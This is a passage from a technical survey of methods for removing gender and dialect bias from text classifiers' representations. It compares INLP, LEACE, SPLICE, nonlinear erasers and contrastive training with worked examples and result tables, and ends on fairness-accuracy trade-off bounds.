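INLP roughly halved GAP for the two pretrained encoders but lowered their accuracy by five to six points. Their DTO, measured from 100 on both scores, hardly changed, going from 26.5 to 26.6 with BERT and from 28.6 to 28.4 with FastText. Only the bag of words improved in both accuracy and GAP.

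The remaining bias also followed the gender make-up of the professions less closely. With BERT, the correlation between the share of women in a profession and the TPR gap in women's favour fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Deleting names and pronouns from the text, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, had reduced this correlation far less. In the bag-of-words model, the words whose influence changed most were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but some of the other affected words had no obvious link to gender.

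Ravfogel and colleagues varied the skew in the dialect tweets from 0.5, where the dialects are evenly mixed, to the usual 0.8. They trained a network with one hidden layer on top of DeepMoji, ran INLP on the hidden layer, and retrained the final layer.

| Skew | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 75 | 19 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 78 | 74 | 29 | 22 |
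| 0.7 | 81 | 66 | 38 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 67 | 45 | 15 |

Accuracy falls most where the skew is high, because dialect then helps predict sentiment in the test tweets too. It also depends on the number of rounds, which Ravfogel and colleagues call a somewhat arbitrary choice. At a skew of 0.8, the first 180 rounds greatly narrowed the gap and hardly changed accuracy, which fell substantially in later rounds. Stopping earlier would therefore have produced a much more accurate model than the one in the last row, with a somewhat larger gap.

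### One direction instead of many

In the worked example, INLP left a difference between the group averages because it projected along the classifier's weights. Projecting along the line that joins the averages, which runs in the direction (2, 1), would have removed the difference at once by sending both averages to (0, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this method, called *mean projection*, with INLP.

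They also explain why INLP needs so many rounds. Its usual classifier, a support vector machine, is fitted to find the widest gap between the two groups, so its weights depend only on the vectors near the boundary. Mean projection uses averages, which depend on every vector. On the word vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 per cent, and INLP took 14 rounds to get as low. The single projection also disturbed the other information less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for INLP.

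After 35 rounds of INLP, the similarities between word vectors agreed better with human judgements, and the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection alone gave a correlation of 0.385, but when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed it with 34 projections in random directions, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average. Most of INLP's gain therefore came from reducing the number of dimensions rather than removing gender information. INLP's later rounds behave much like random deletions, so they may also remove information about the task.

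For the biographies they followed the within-class approach and computed one mean direction for each profession, 28 in all. They reran INLP on the same data:

| Features | Original: accuracy | GAP | INLP: accuracy | GAP | Mean projection: accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 77.6 | 18.2 | 77.1 | 11.1 | 76.7 | 0.1 |
| FastText | 77.9 | 17.2 | 73.6 | 10.3 | 75.6 | 9.2 |
| BERT | 74.7 | 15.3 | 74.7 | 6.5 | 75.2 | 8.7 |

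Mean projection is better on both measures with FastText. With BERT it is half a point more accurate but has the larger GAP. The figure of 0.1 for the bag of words is almost certainly an error, because a single changed prediction among the few female rappers in the test set would lift GAP from zero to almost 0.6. INLP's gain in accuracy with the bag of words did not recur in this rerun, and the BERT classifier started six points below the original one, which makes the BERT comparison less reliable. The table does support the claim that 28 directions can do about as well as 150 or 300.

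### The smallest edit that equalises the averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that features are linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same average feature vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. So if all groups share one average vector, no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

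Their definition of guarding concerns the loss, while Ravfogel and colleagues' concerns accuracy, and data can satisfy the first but not the second. Suppose four women have scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four men have 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average zero, so the scores are of no use for lowering the cross-entropy. Yet the rule "a positive score means a man" is right for six of the eight people. Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that a single projection cannot always prevent this, because some datasets with $d$ dimensions remain almost separable after any one projection, with errors on only about one in $d$ members of the smaller group. Such cases arise only in lopsided data with outliers, and the accuracy of predicting gender from the word vectors did fall to the level of guessing.

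Many transformations equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. Belrose and colleagues derive a formula for it, so it needs no rounds of training. The formula first rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally (*whitening*), then projects out the directions that covary with the attribute, and finally reverses the rescaling. For two groups with the difference $\delta$ between their averages, overall average $m$ and an invertible feature covariance $\Sigma$, it reduces to

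$$r(x)=x-\frac{v\cdot(x-m)}{v\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad v=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The vector $v$ has the direction of the weights of a classifier that takes each feature's reliability into account. In the worked example, suppose the two features are uncorrelated within each gender and have variances of 8 and 3. Then $v$ points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), as do the weights of INLP's first classifier. INLP and LEACE both move every vector until its score on that classifier is zero, but INLP moves it along the weights and LEACE along the difference between the averages. A biography at (3, −1) has a score of 1. INLP moves it to (2.4, −1.8), LEACE to (2, −1.5) and mean projection to (1, −2). Only LEACE and mean projection equalise the averages, and LEACE moves the vectors less, with a mean squared movement of 11 over the whole dataset against 12 for mean projection.

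The saving is larger in real features with many correlated dimensions. On BERT's representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit, but INLP did not. In a test that removed part-of-speech information, a concept with 18 values, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left traces of the concept.

LEACE's effect on fairness depends on whether the final layer is refitted. With the original profession classifier, editing the features lowered accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent and GAP from 19.8 to 8.4, a better trade-off than INLP's. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited features, accuracy recovered to 78.1 per cent but GAP rose to 15.8. INLP's published figures come from a retrained layer, so the second result is the appropriate one to compare with them. On that comparison, LEACE lowers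 accuracy by about one point and GAP by a fifth, whereas INLP lowered accuracy by almost six points and GAP by half.

The likely reason is that LEACE here equalised the averages for women and men overall, but not within each profession, such as nursing or surgery. A refitted classifier can use any feature that still differs between the genders within a profession. Mean projection with a separate direction for each profession reduced GAP by 43 per cent on BERT's features, which fits this explanation, though the starting models differed.

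### Sparing the information the task needs

A small edit can still hit the wrong features. LEACE treats all movement alike, whether it affects the prediction of professions or something irrelevant. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLICE, must remove the covariance between the features and the protected attribute $z$, as LEACE does, and leave the covariance with the task label $y$ exactly as it was:

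$$P\,\Sigma_{xz}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy}=\Sigma_{xy}$$

SPLICE moves the vectors less than any other projection that satisfies both conditions. Such a projection exists only if, after whitening, no direction that covaries with the label lies entirely within the subspace of directions that covary with the attribute.

They also prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either. This limits the value of all such refinements, including their own. In the worked example, mean projection leaves all vectors on one line and LEACE leaves them on another, but a vector's position on the first line determines its position on the second, so the refitted classifier only has to rescale its weights. The choice among mean projection with a single direction, LEACE and SPLICE therefore matters only if the final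 layer is left unchanged or if regularisation penalises large weights.

Holstege and colleagues tested the case with regularisation on the task of distinguishing professors from other people. They fine-tuned BERT on samples in which being a professor was correlated with being male to varying degrees, then tested it on data without that correlation. SPLICE's advantage over LEACE grew as the training correlation increased, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and label with the lowest score. A strong correlation makes the gender and task directions more similar, so an eraser that doesn't account for the task removes more of the information the classifier needs.

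Holstege and colleagues also tested Llama language models without retraining the final layer. The models continued prompts that mention an occupation, and the aim was to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) while keeping factual gender (a waitress is a woman). In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a one-unit rise in an occupation's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6. After LEACE or SPLICE the factor was about 0.8, a slight bias the other way. The factor for factual gender was originally 15.7, and became 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. In Llama 3, the factor for factual gender fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLICE. By preserving a covariance, SPLICE thus protects the factual information better than LEACE does, but it does not keep the model's predictions unchanged. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory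 of when it should help.

Another approach separates the task from the unwanted concept before erasing anything. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that this step raised worst-group accuracy for every eraser it tested on four datasets, including the biographies. The comparison covers only models with very little linear leakage. When weaker erasure was allowed, several of the ordinary erasers recovered much of their accuracy, and the advantage of separating first shrank.

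### Removing nonlinear traces

All these projections leave whatever a nonlinear attacker can find. Even after mean projection, a small neural network identified the gender of the word vectors 81.6 per cent of the time. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extended INLP by replacing its linear classifiers with neural networks. In each round, a network $f$ with one hidden layer learns to predict the attribute, with a positive score for one group and a negative score for the other. The method then moves each vector towards the boundary where the score is zero:

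$$x_{\mathrm{new}}=x-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If $f$ is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the formula reduces to INLP's projection. If $f$ is curved, the direction of the step varies from vector to vector. For example, if $f(x)=x_1^2-x_2$, the vector (1, 0) has a score of 1. The gradient there is (2, −1), with squared length 5, so the step leads to (0.6, 0.2), where the score is 0.16. The method repeats the round because one step does not always reach the boundary and a new network may find other evidence. Unlike INLP, it does not flatten the features into fewer dimensions.

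Moving vectors against the gradient of an ordinary cross-entropy loss would work badly here, because that gradient is tiny for examples the network classifies with confidence, which are the ones that reveal the group most clearly. At a predicted probability of 0.99, cross-entropy multiplies $\nabla f$ by 0.01, while the loss used to derive the formula above multiplies it by the score itself, 4.6.

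Iskander and colleagues compared their method with three others, including RLACE and kernel erasure. RLACE trains a linear projection against a linear adversary. Kernel erasure does the same in a much larger set of features, which a *kernel*, a function measuring the similarity of two inputs, defines implicitly. A projection that is linear in those features can be nonlinear in the original ones. To measure leakage, they used an attacker that was a neural network with two hidden layers. The biographies' features came from frozen BERT.

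| Method | Biographies: accuracy | GAP | Leakage | Tweets: accuracy | GAP | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 | 15.6 | 99.3 | 73.9 | 30.2 | 75.7 |
| INLP | 75.7 | 13.5 | 95.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 62.3 |
| RLACE | 79.8 | 13.5 | 98.6 | 73.0 | 13.5 | 61.9 |
| Kernel erasure | 78.2 | 13.7 | 97.4 | 72.9 | 29.3 | 73.6 |
| Gradient-based projection | 78.8 | 9.9 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 9.2 | 56.5 |

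Gradient-based projection has the smallest GAP and leakage on both datasets and loses only about one point of accuracy. Its lead over INLP on the biographies is partly due to INLP's weak performance in this experiment, where it reduced GAP by only two points, compared with nine in the original experiment. INLP did much better with features from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Its GAP was 10.7 at an accuracy of 76.8 per cent, compared with 9.5 and 77.5 for the gradient-based method. When Iskander and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the professions first, INLP changed almost nothing, while their gradient-based method reduced GAP from 13.5 to 9.6 and accuracy from 85.2 to 83.7.

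Gradient-based projection also reduces leakage to a different kind of classifier from the network it trains against. On word vectors, a support vector machine with a curved boundary recovered gender 94.4 per cent of the time after INLP and 69.9 per cent after gradient-based projection. It recovered gender 96.2 per cent of the time after kernel erasure, whose protection is known not to carry over from one kernel to another.

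Kernels have done better when the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, adapted INLP to continuous attributes such as age. Each round finds the direction in the kernel's features that best predicts the attribute and projects it out. They compared this with removing linear information from the original features, using census data from Montana to predict income with age as the protected attribute. Linear removal made the predictions less dependent on age up to a point, after which the error kept rising without any gain in fairness. The kernel version also lost accuracy, but it kept getting fairer. It stores a number for every pair of training examples, which would be about 65 billion numbers for the biographies.

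Thorough nonlinear erasure can also reduce accuracy. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) project the features so that the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. They found that strong erasure often requires removing a large part of the feature space. On the biographies, two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, erased gender more completely than theirs but kept less information about professions. *MUtE* (2026) addresses the same problem and also uses neural networks to measure how much of the erased information remains, on both the biographies and the tweets.

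A more recent method tries to delete gender and nothing else. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns a feature vector $x$ into a new vector $z$, and a decoder that has to reconstruct $x$ from $z$ and the person's gender $c$. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, $z$ does not need to contain it, but $z$ must contain everything else that the reconstruction requires. The loss is

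$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|x_i-d(z_i,c_i)\right\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,c)$$

where $d$ is the decoder and HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only if $z$ and $c$ are independent. Training uses no profession labels. On BERT's features of the biographies, the erased vectors gave a better trade-off between gender leakage and profession accuracy than every other eraser in the comparison. Those included both versions of Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear eraser, one of which does use task labels. The comparison covers leakage and accuracy, not how evenly a classifier treats men and women.

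Simai and colleagues prove that an eraser with perfect reconstruction and perfect independence removes every trace of the attribute and preserves all other information. Training on finite data reaches neither condition exactly. The proof also assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the attribute. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption caused only small losses. The biographies depart from it considerably, since most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men. A vector that revealed everyone's profession would therefore also reveal something about their gender, and no eraser can remove that information about gender without losing some information about profession.

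## Joint contrastive training on four datasets

Projection edits features that a model has already learned. Contrastive training, like adversarial debiasing, changes what the model learns, but it needs no discriminator. Its extra loss depends only on how similar the representations in a batch are to one another.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced the loss for classifying images. Each example in a batch serves in turn as the *anchor*. The other examples of its class are its *positives*, and the examples of all other classes are its *negatives*. The method scales every representation $h$ to length 1, so the product $h_i\cdot h_j$ measures similarity on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The loss is

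$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}=\sum_{i}\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot h_p/\tau)}{\sum_{q\neq i}\exp(h_i\cdot h_q/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of anchor $i$'s positives, $|P(i)|$ is their number and $\tau$ is a setting called the *temperature*. The fraction compares the anchor's similarity to one positive with its similarities to everything else in the batch. The loss is low when the positives are close to the anchor and the negatives are far away.

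Take a batch of four tweets whose representations have two features, the first reflecting dialect and the second sentiment:

| Tweet | Sentiment | Dialect | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happy | African American English | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | happy | Standard American English | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | sad | African American English | (0.8, −0.6) |
| 4 | sad | Standard American English | (−0.8, −0.6) |

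With tweet 1 as the anchor, the similarities to tweets 2, 3 and 4 are −0.28, 0.28 and −1. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are 0.76, 1.32 and 0.37, which add up to 2.45. Tweet 2 is the only positive, so the fraction is 0.76/2.45 = 0.31 and the loss for this anchor is −log 0.31 = 1.17. The other three anchors have the same loss, so the total is 4.70. If the encoder shrank the dialect feature to ±0.6 and stretched the sentiment feature to ±0.8, the similarity between tweets 1 and 2 would rise to 0.28 and the total loss would fall to 2.46.

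A lower temperature magnifies differences in similarity. At a temperature of 0.1, the original representations would give a loss of 5.6 per anchor instead of 1.17, so positives that are far from their anchor would have more influence on training.

The position of the average over the positives also matters. When Khosla and colleagues moved it inside the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, dropped from 78.7 to 67.4 per cent. In *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022) suggest this is because this version's condition is already met when a single positive is closer to the anchor than all the negatives are.

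On its own, this loss can leave a bias in place. In the skewed training set, four out of five positives of a happy tweet in African American English are in the same dialect. Barbano and colleagues argue that training will mostly align same-dialect pairs, because they are easier to align, and neglect the positives from the other group. They tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where 99.9 per cent of the training images of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit. On images whose colour was unrelated to the digit, a model trained with a version of the supervised contrastive loss was 24.4 per cent accurate, compared with 11.8 per cent for ordinary training. Adding a penalty that evened out the distances between images with the same colour and images with different colours raised accuracy to 89.5 per cent.

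### Subtracting a loss on the protected attribute

Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, dealt with the bias by using the loss twice. Their objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}+\beta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}}$ has the same formula as $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}$, except that an anchor's positives are the examples that share its protected attribute. It is low when the representations cluster by dialect. Because of the minus sign, training raises it, which breaks up those clusters.

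The two contrastive losses have the same denominator, which cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fcl}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i\left(\bar s_i^{\,\mathrm{group}}-\bar s_i^{\,\mathrm{class}}\right)$$

where $\bar s_i^{\,\mathrm{group}}$ is the anchor's average similarity to other members of its group and $\bar s_i^{\,\mathrm{class}}$ its average similarity to other members of its class. In the batch of four, these averages are 0.28 and −0.28 for every anchor, so the difference is 0.56 per anchor and 2.24 in total. After the encoder has shrunk the dialect feature, the total is −2.24.

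This form shows which pairs of tweets affect training. Suppose a batch of 1,000 has the same skew as the training set, and the anchor is a happy tweet in African American English. Of the other tweets, 499 share its sentiment and 499 share its dialect. The 399 that share both have equal weight in the two averages and cancel out, and the 400 that share neither are in neither average. That leaves 100 happy tweets in the other dialect, which the loss pulls towards the anchor, and 100 sad tweets in the same dialect, which it pushes away. The contrastive part therefore uses only tweets that go against the correlation between dialect and sentiment.

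Unlike an adversarial loss, the contrastive part of the loss is bounded, because similarities lie between −1 and 1. The encoder does not have to adapt to a changing adversary, and the method adds no parameters to the model.

Shen and colleagues tested two versions. In *joint* training, the encoder and classifier learn together from the whole objective. In *pipelined* training, the encoder first learns from the two contrastive losses alone, and a logistic classifier then learns the task from the finished representations. Khosla and colleagues also trained in two stages, but their first stage used the class loss with nothing subtracted, so the loss kept the denominator that pushes different classes apart.

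### Results on the four datasets

The comparison covered the dialect tweets, the biographies and two further datasets. One is a set of English tweets labelled as hate speech or not, with 31,000 for training. The labels also give each tweet's author's gender, race and age. Shen and colleagues used age (over 29 or not) as the protected attribute because earlier work had found the largest bias there. The other dataset is imSitu, a set of photographs of people doing things, with gender as the protected attribute. It has 211 activities with only about 110 images each, so Shen and colleagues merged the activities into 12 broader classes, with 12,000 training images in total.

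In all four tasks the large encoder was frozen, and training updated two layers of 300 units on top of it. For the tweets and biographies, the frozen encoders were DeepMoji and BERT, as in earlier work. For hate speech and images, Shen and colleagues had first trained or fine-tuned the encoder on the task itself. The baselines were a plain model, INLP, and the diverse adversarial ensemble with three discriminators. The figures are averages over ten runs:

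| Method | Tweets: accuracy | GAP | Hate speech: accuracy | GAP | Biographies: accuracy | GAP | Images: accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 40.2 | 85.0 | 18.0 | 82.2 | 16.7 | 59.0 | 11.8 |
| INLP | 72.8 | 36.8 | 83.8 | 13.4 | 79.4 | 15.5 | 57.4 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial | 74.5 | 30.6 | 84.0 | 17.3 | 79.7 | 16.8 | 58.4 | 10.6 |
| Contrastive, joint | 75.8 | 13.9 | 83.6 | 13.5 | 81.7 | 16.8 | 57.1 | 10.4 |
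| Contrastive, pipelined | 76.0 | 14.4 | 84.0 | 14.0 | 56.6 | 7.4 | 57.7 | 9.4 |

On the dialect tweets, which have a balanced test set, joint training cut GAP by about two thirds and raised accuracy by almost four points. The standard deviation in GAP between runs was 0.4 points, compared with 2.9 for the adversarial ensemble. Joint training was faster than the ensemble on every dataset.

The adversarial baseline was weaker here than in *Diverse Adversaries*, where an ensemble of the same design reached a GAP of 18.5 on these tweets at the same accuracy. Against that result, the contrastive method's advantage in GAP shrinks from about 17 points to less than 5. The advantage disappeared when Shen and colleagues reran the methods under common tuning for the *fairlib* library. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) quotes these later, less favourable figures for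 its contrastive baseline.

On hate speech, joint training and INLP had nearly the same GAP and accuracy. The training and test data have the same distribution, so giving up a correlation doesn't improve accuracy, and every method lost 1 to 1.5 points. On the images, joint training, INLP and the adversarial ensemble had GAPs within 0.2 points of one another. The pipelined version's GAP was about one point better than theirs, or roughly 2.5 standard errors.

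Neither joint training nor the adversarial ensemble reduced GAP on the biographies. The pipelined version more than halved GAP but lowered accuracy by over 25 points, a poor trade-off by most standards. The distance to the optimum (DTO), measured from 100 on both scores, is 24.4 for the plain model, 24.9 for joint training and 44.0 for the pipelined version.

The way Shen and colleagues chose settings may have contributed to these results. For each method, they first found the best accuracy it could reach on the development set, then looked for the smallest GAP at an accuracy as close to that as possible. This rules out settings that give up much accuracy for fairness. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues had used 300 rounds of INLP to bring GAP down to 9.5 on biographies, at an accuracy of 75.2 per cent. Shen and colleagues write that a standard procedure for choosing models is "desperately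 needed".

They also removed each contrastive loss in turn. On the tweets, the full objective was better on every measure than cross-entropy with only the class loss added or only the group loss subtracted. On the images, it had the best accuracy and roughly matched the best partial version on bias. The result on the tweets is expected from the algebra, because with the class loss alone, the tweets that share both sentiment and dialect with the anchor no longer cancel out, and they are the majority of its positives.

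### Why the biographies did not improve

Shen and colleagues blame the number of classes. With 28 professions to separate, they suggest, training cannot find a good arrangement, the members of each class stay scattered, and the contrastive losses have less effect. To check this, they kept only the nurses and surgeons, two professions with opposite gender stereotypes, and trained each method on this two-class task:

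| Method | Accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.6 | 16.7 |
| INLP | 96.6 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial | 96.4 | 10.4 |
| Contrastive, joint | 94.6 | 4.9 |

Joint training now reduced GAP by 70 per cent but raised the error rate from 3.4 to 5.4 per cent. The adversarial ensemble removed more than a third of GAP with almost no loss of accuracy. So joint training can work on biographies, but this test changes more than the number of classes, because the only two professions left are both large and each is dominated by one gender.

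In a follow-up, *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested some class counts between 2 and 28 by adding professions two at a time: photographers and teachers, then dentists and psychologists, then software engineers and models. Joint training had one of the best DTOs with two professions, was competitive with four and six, and had one of the worst with eight. On fairness alone, it was among the better methods with two professions, but with four or more it was only slightly fairer than the plain model. Shen and colleagues conclude that contrastive losses work less well as the number of classes grows.

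Other results make it doubtful that the number of classes alone explains this. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Khosla and colleagues reached 81.4 per cent accuracy with a contrastive loss and a large network, 0.8 points above the best published result for the same network with cross-entropy. The images of activities have 12 classes, more than the eight at which the follow-up ended, and joint training matched INLP and the adversarial ensemble on GAP there. A contrastive loss can evidently separate many classes, but removing a bias at the same time may be harder.

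The algebra suggests a more specific cause. In the tweets, pairs that share both labels cancel out because the average sentiment class is as large as the average dialect group. In the biographies they usually don't, because most professions are much smaller than either gender group. A training batch of 2,048 biographies contains on average about 98 nurses, 89 of them women, and 944 women altogether. When the anchor is a female nurse, each other nurse has a weight of about 1/97 in the class average, but each other woman has a weight of only 1/943 in the group average. The other female nurses therefore supply about 90 per cent of the total pull on the anchor's representation, and the nine male nurses supply the rest. Most of the training signal thus brings female nurses closer to one another, which does not help mix the genders.

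The same calculation for the smaller tasks follows the pattern in the follow-up:

| Professions in the task | Share of the pull on a female nurse that comes from male nurses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 87% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 8 | 13% |
| 28 | 10% |

With only nurses and surgeons, there are almost as many nurses (12,316) as women (12,497), so the cancellation is nearly complete. With four professions, the cancellation is largely lost, and the gains in fairness also became slight. On this account, the gains depend on the size of a class relative to the size of a group, and adding classes reduces the gains by making each class smaller. This explanation is partial, because the calculation covers one kind of anchor and leaves out the cross-entropy. It is consistent with another result in the follow-up, where a variant that compares men and women within one profession had a better balance of accuracy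 and fairness with four or more professions.

Some combinations of occupation and gender are also too rare to appear in every batch. The follow-up lists a batch size of 2,048 for the biographies, so a batch has about seven rappers, of whom 0.7 on average are women. About half of all batches would contain no female rapper and so couldn't bring male and female rappers closer together. GAP nevertheless gives rappers the same weight as professors. Khosla and colleagues guarantee each anchor at least one positive by putting two altered copies of every image into the batch, but copying a male rapper's biography would not add a female rapper.

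The cancelled denominator probably also explains the pipelined version's loss of accuracy. In the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, the denominator pushes every class away from every other. Without it, the loss only requires that people in the same profession are close together and that people of the same gender are not close together on average. An encoder could achieve this by placing the 28 professions in two opposite clusters, each with half of the women and half of the men. The logistic classifier then couldn't distinguish the professions within a cluster. Joint training avoids this because the cross-entropy continues to separate the professions. The tweets have only two sentiments, so two clusters are enough to separate them, and the pipelined version did very well on this dataset. On the images it lost little accuracy despite the 12 classes, perhaps because the frozen encoder had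 already learned to distinguish the activities.

### The combined score

Despite these results, Shen and colleagues rank joint training first on the biographies. They base the ranking on a single *trade-off score*:

$$\tfrac12 N(\mathrm{accuracy})+\tfrac14 N(1-\mathrm{GAP})+\tfrac18 N(1-\mathrm{leakage}_h)+\tfrac18 N(1-\mathrm{leakage}_{\hat y})$$

All quantities are fractions here, and $N$ divides each by the best value that any of the compared methods reached on the dataset. The two leakage terms are measured with a linear attacker, one on the last hidden layer ($h$) and the other on the output ($\hat y$). A method that had the best value for every quantity would score 1.

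The last column of the next table leaves out leakage and gives its share to GAP, so that accuracy and GAP each count for half:

| Method | Accuracy | GAP | Leakage, hidden layer | Leakage, output | Published score | Score without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.2 | 16.7 | 99.2 | 92.7 | 0.76 | 0.950 |
| INLP | 79.4 | 15.5 | 92.8 | 67.0 | 0.85 | 0.939 |
| Adversarial | 79.7 | 16.8 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 0.92 | 0.934 |
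| Contrastive, joint | 81.7 | 16.8 | 75.2 | 66.4 | 0.93 | 0.946 |
| Contrastive, pipelined | 56.6 | 7.4 | 66.7 | 61.1 | 0.84 | 0.844 |

Without leakage, the plain model moves from last place to first. The order is the same if accuracy keeps twice the weight of GAP, as in the original formula. The plain model is slightly better than joint training and the adversarial ensemble on both measures, so no weighting of the two can put either method ahead of it. INLP would overtake the plain model only if GAP counted for more than about 70 per cent of the score. Joint training therefore overtakes the plain model in the published ranking only because it hides gender better. Its narrow lead over the adversarial ensemble comes from higher accuracy, since the ensemble's two leakage terms add up to slightly more than joint training's.

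Leakage also affects the overall score more than its weight of a quarter suggests. The best fairness score on the biographies is 92.7, so one point of GAP changes that term by about 1 per cent. The best value of 100 minus hidden-layer leakage is 33.3, so one point of leakage changes its term by 3 per cent. After weighting, a point of GAP changes the overall score by 0.0027 and a point of hidden-layer leakage by 0.0037, even though the formula gives GAP twice the weight. Every term is relative to the best competitor, so adding or removing a method would change these values.

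Leaving out leakage in the same way on the other datasets keeps joint training first on the dialect tweets, but INLP overtakes it by 0.002 on hate speech. On the images, joint training comes last, though all five methods are within about 0.01 of one another. The published scores for the images also don't match the published averages. The formula gives 0.98 for INLP and 0.96 for joint training when applied to those averages, but the paper lists 0.97 and 0.98.

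Whether leakage should count towards the score depends on the purpose of debiasing. If an outsider might obtain the representations and infer people's gender from them, lower leakage is a benefit in itself. If the goal is for a classifier to recognise male and female nurses equally often, lower leakage is at most a means to that goal. On the biographies, hidden-layer leakage fell by 24 points but GAP did not improve.

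A score without leakage would still depend on how the researchers picked one model to represent each method. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues compared INLP with three adversarial methods on biographies grouped by gender and economic status. They selected models by seven different rules, and every method had the best DTO under at least one of them. INLP's DTO was the best of the four (41.9) when they selected the most accurate models and by far the worst (70.2) when they selected the fairest.

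## When fairness has to cost accuracy

On the dialect tweets, adversarial and contrastive training made classifiers both fairer and more accurate, while INLP usually made them less accurate. The methods account for only part of this difference. The definition of fairness and the make-up of the test set also matter, because together they can limit how accurate any method can be.

### The limit under demographic parity

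A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who truly belong to the positive class. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a binary classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

The proof is short. For group $a$, let $b_a$ be the base rate, $p_a$ the share of members who receive the positive prediction, and $e_a$ the error rate. False positives push $p_a$ above $b_a$ and false negatives pull it below, so the two can differ by no more than the share of wrong predictions: $|b_a-p_a|\le e_a$. Therefore

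$$|b_0-b_1|\le|b_0-p_0|+|p_0-p_1|+|p_1-b_1|\le e_0+|p_0-p_1|+e_1$$

Under demographic parity the middle term is zero, which gives the result. If parity holds only approximately, the same line gives

$$e_0+e_1\ge|b_0-b_1|-|p_0-p_1|$$

so each point of parity gap lowers the minimum by one point.

The bound holds for every model and training method, and it counts both groups equally whatever their size. Overall accuracy can fall less when the groups differ in size, because a model can concentrate its errors in the smaller group. The overall error rate is then at least the smaller group's share of the data times the difference in base rates.

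Zhao and Gordon used the Adult census data, in which 31.0 per cent of the men and 11.3 per cent of the women have high incomes, to test an adversary on the last hidden layer. The last column below shows the approximate bound applied to their results. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Weight of the adversarial loss | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap | Lowest possible sum |
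|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Error rises as the parity gap falls, as the theory would suggest, but it is always far above the theoretical lower bound. Removing most of the parity gap lowered accuracy by about one point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. Under the bound, this further loss of accuracy was not necessary.

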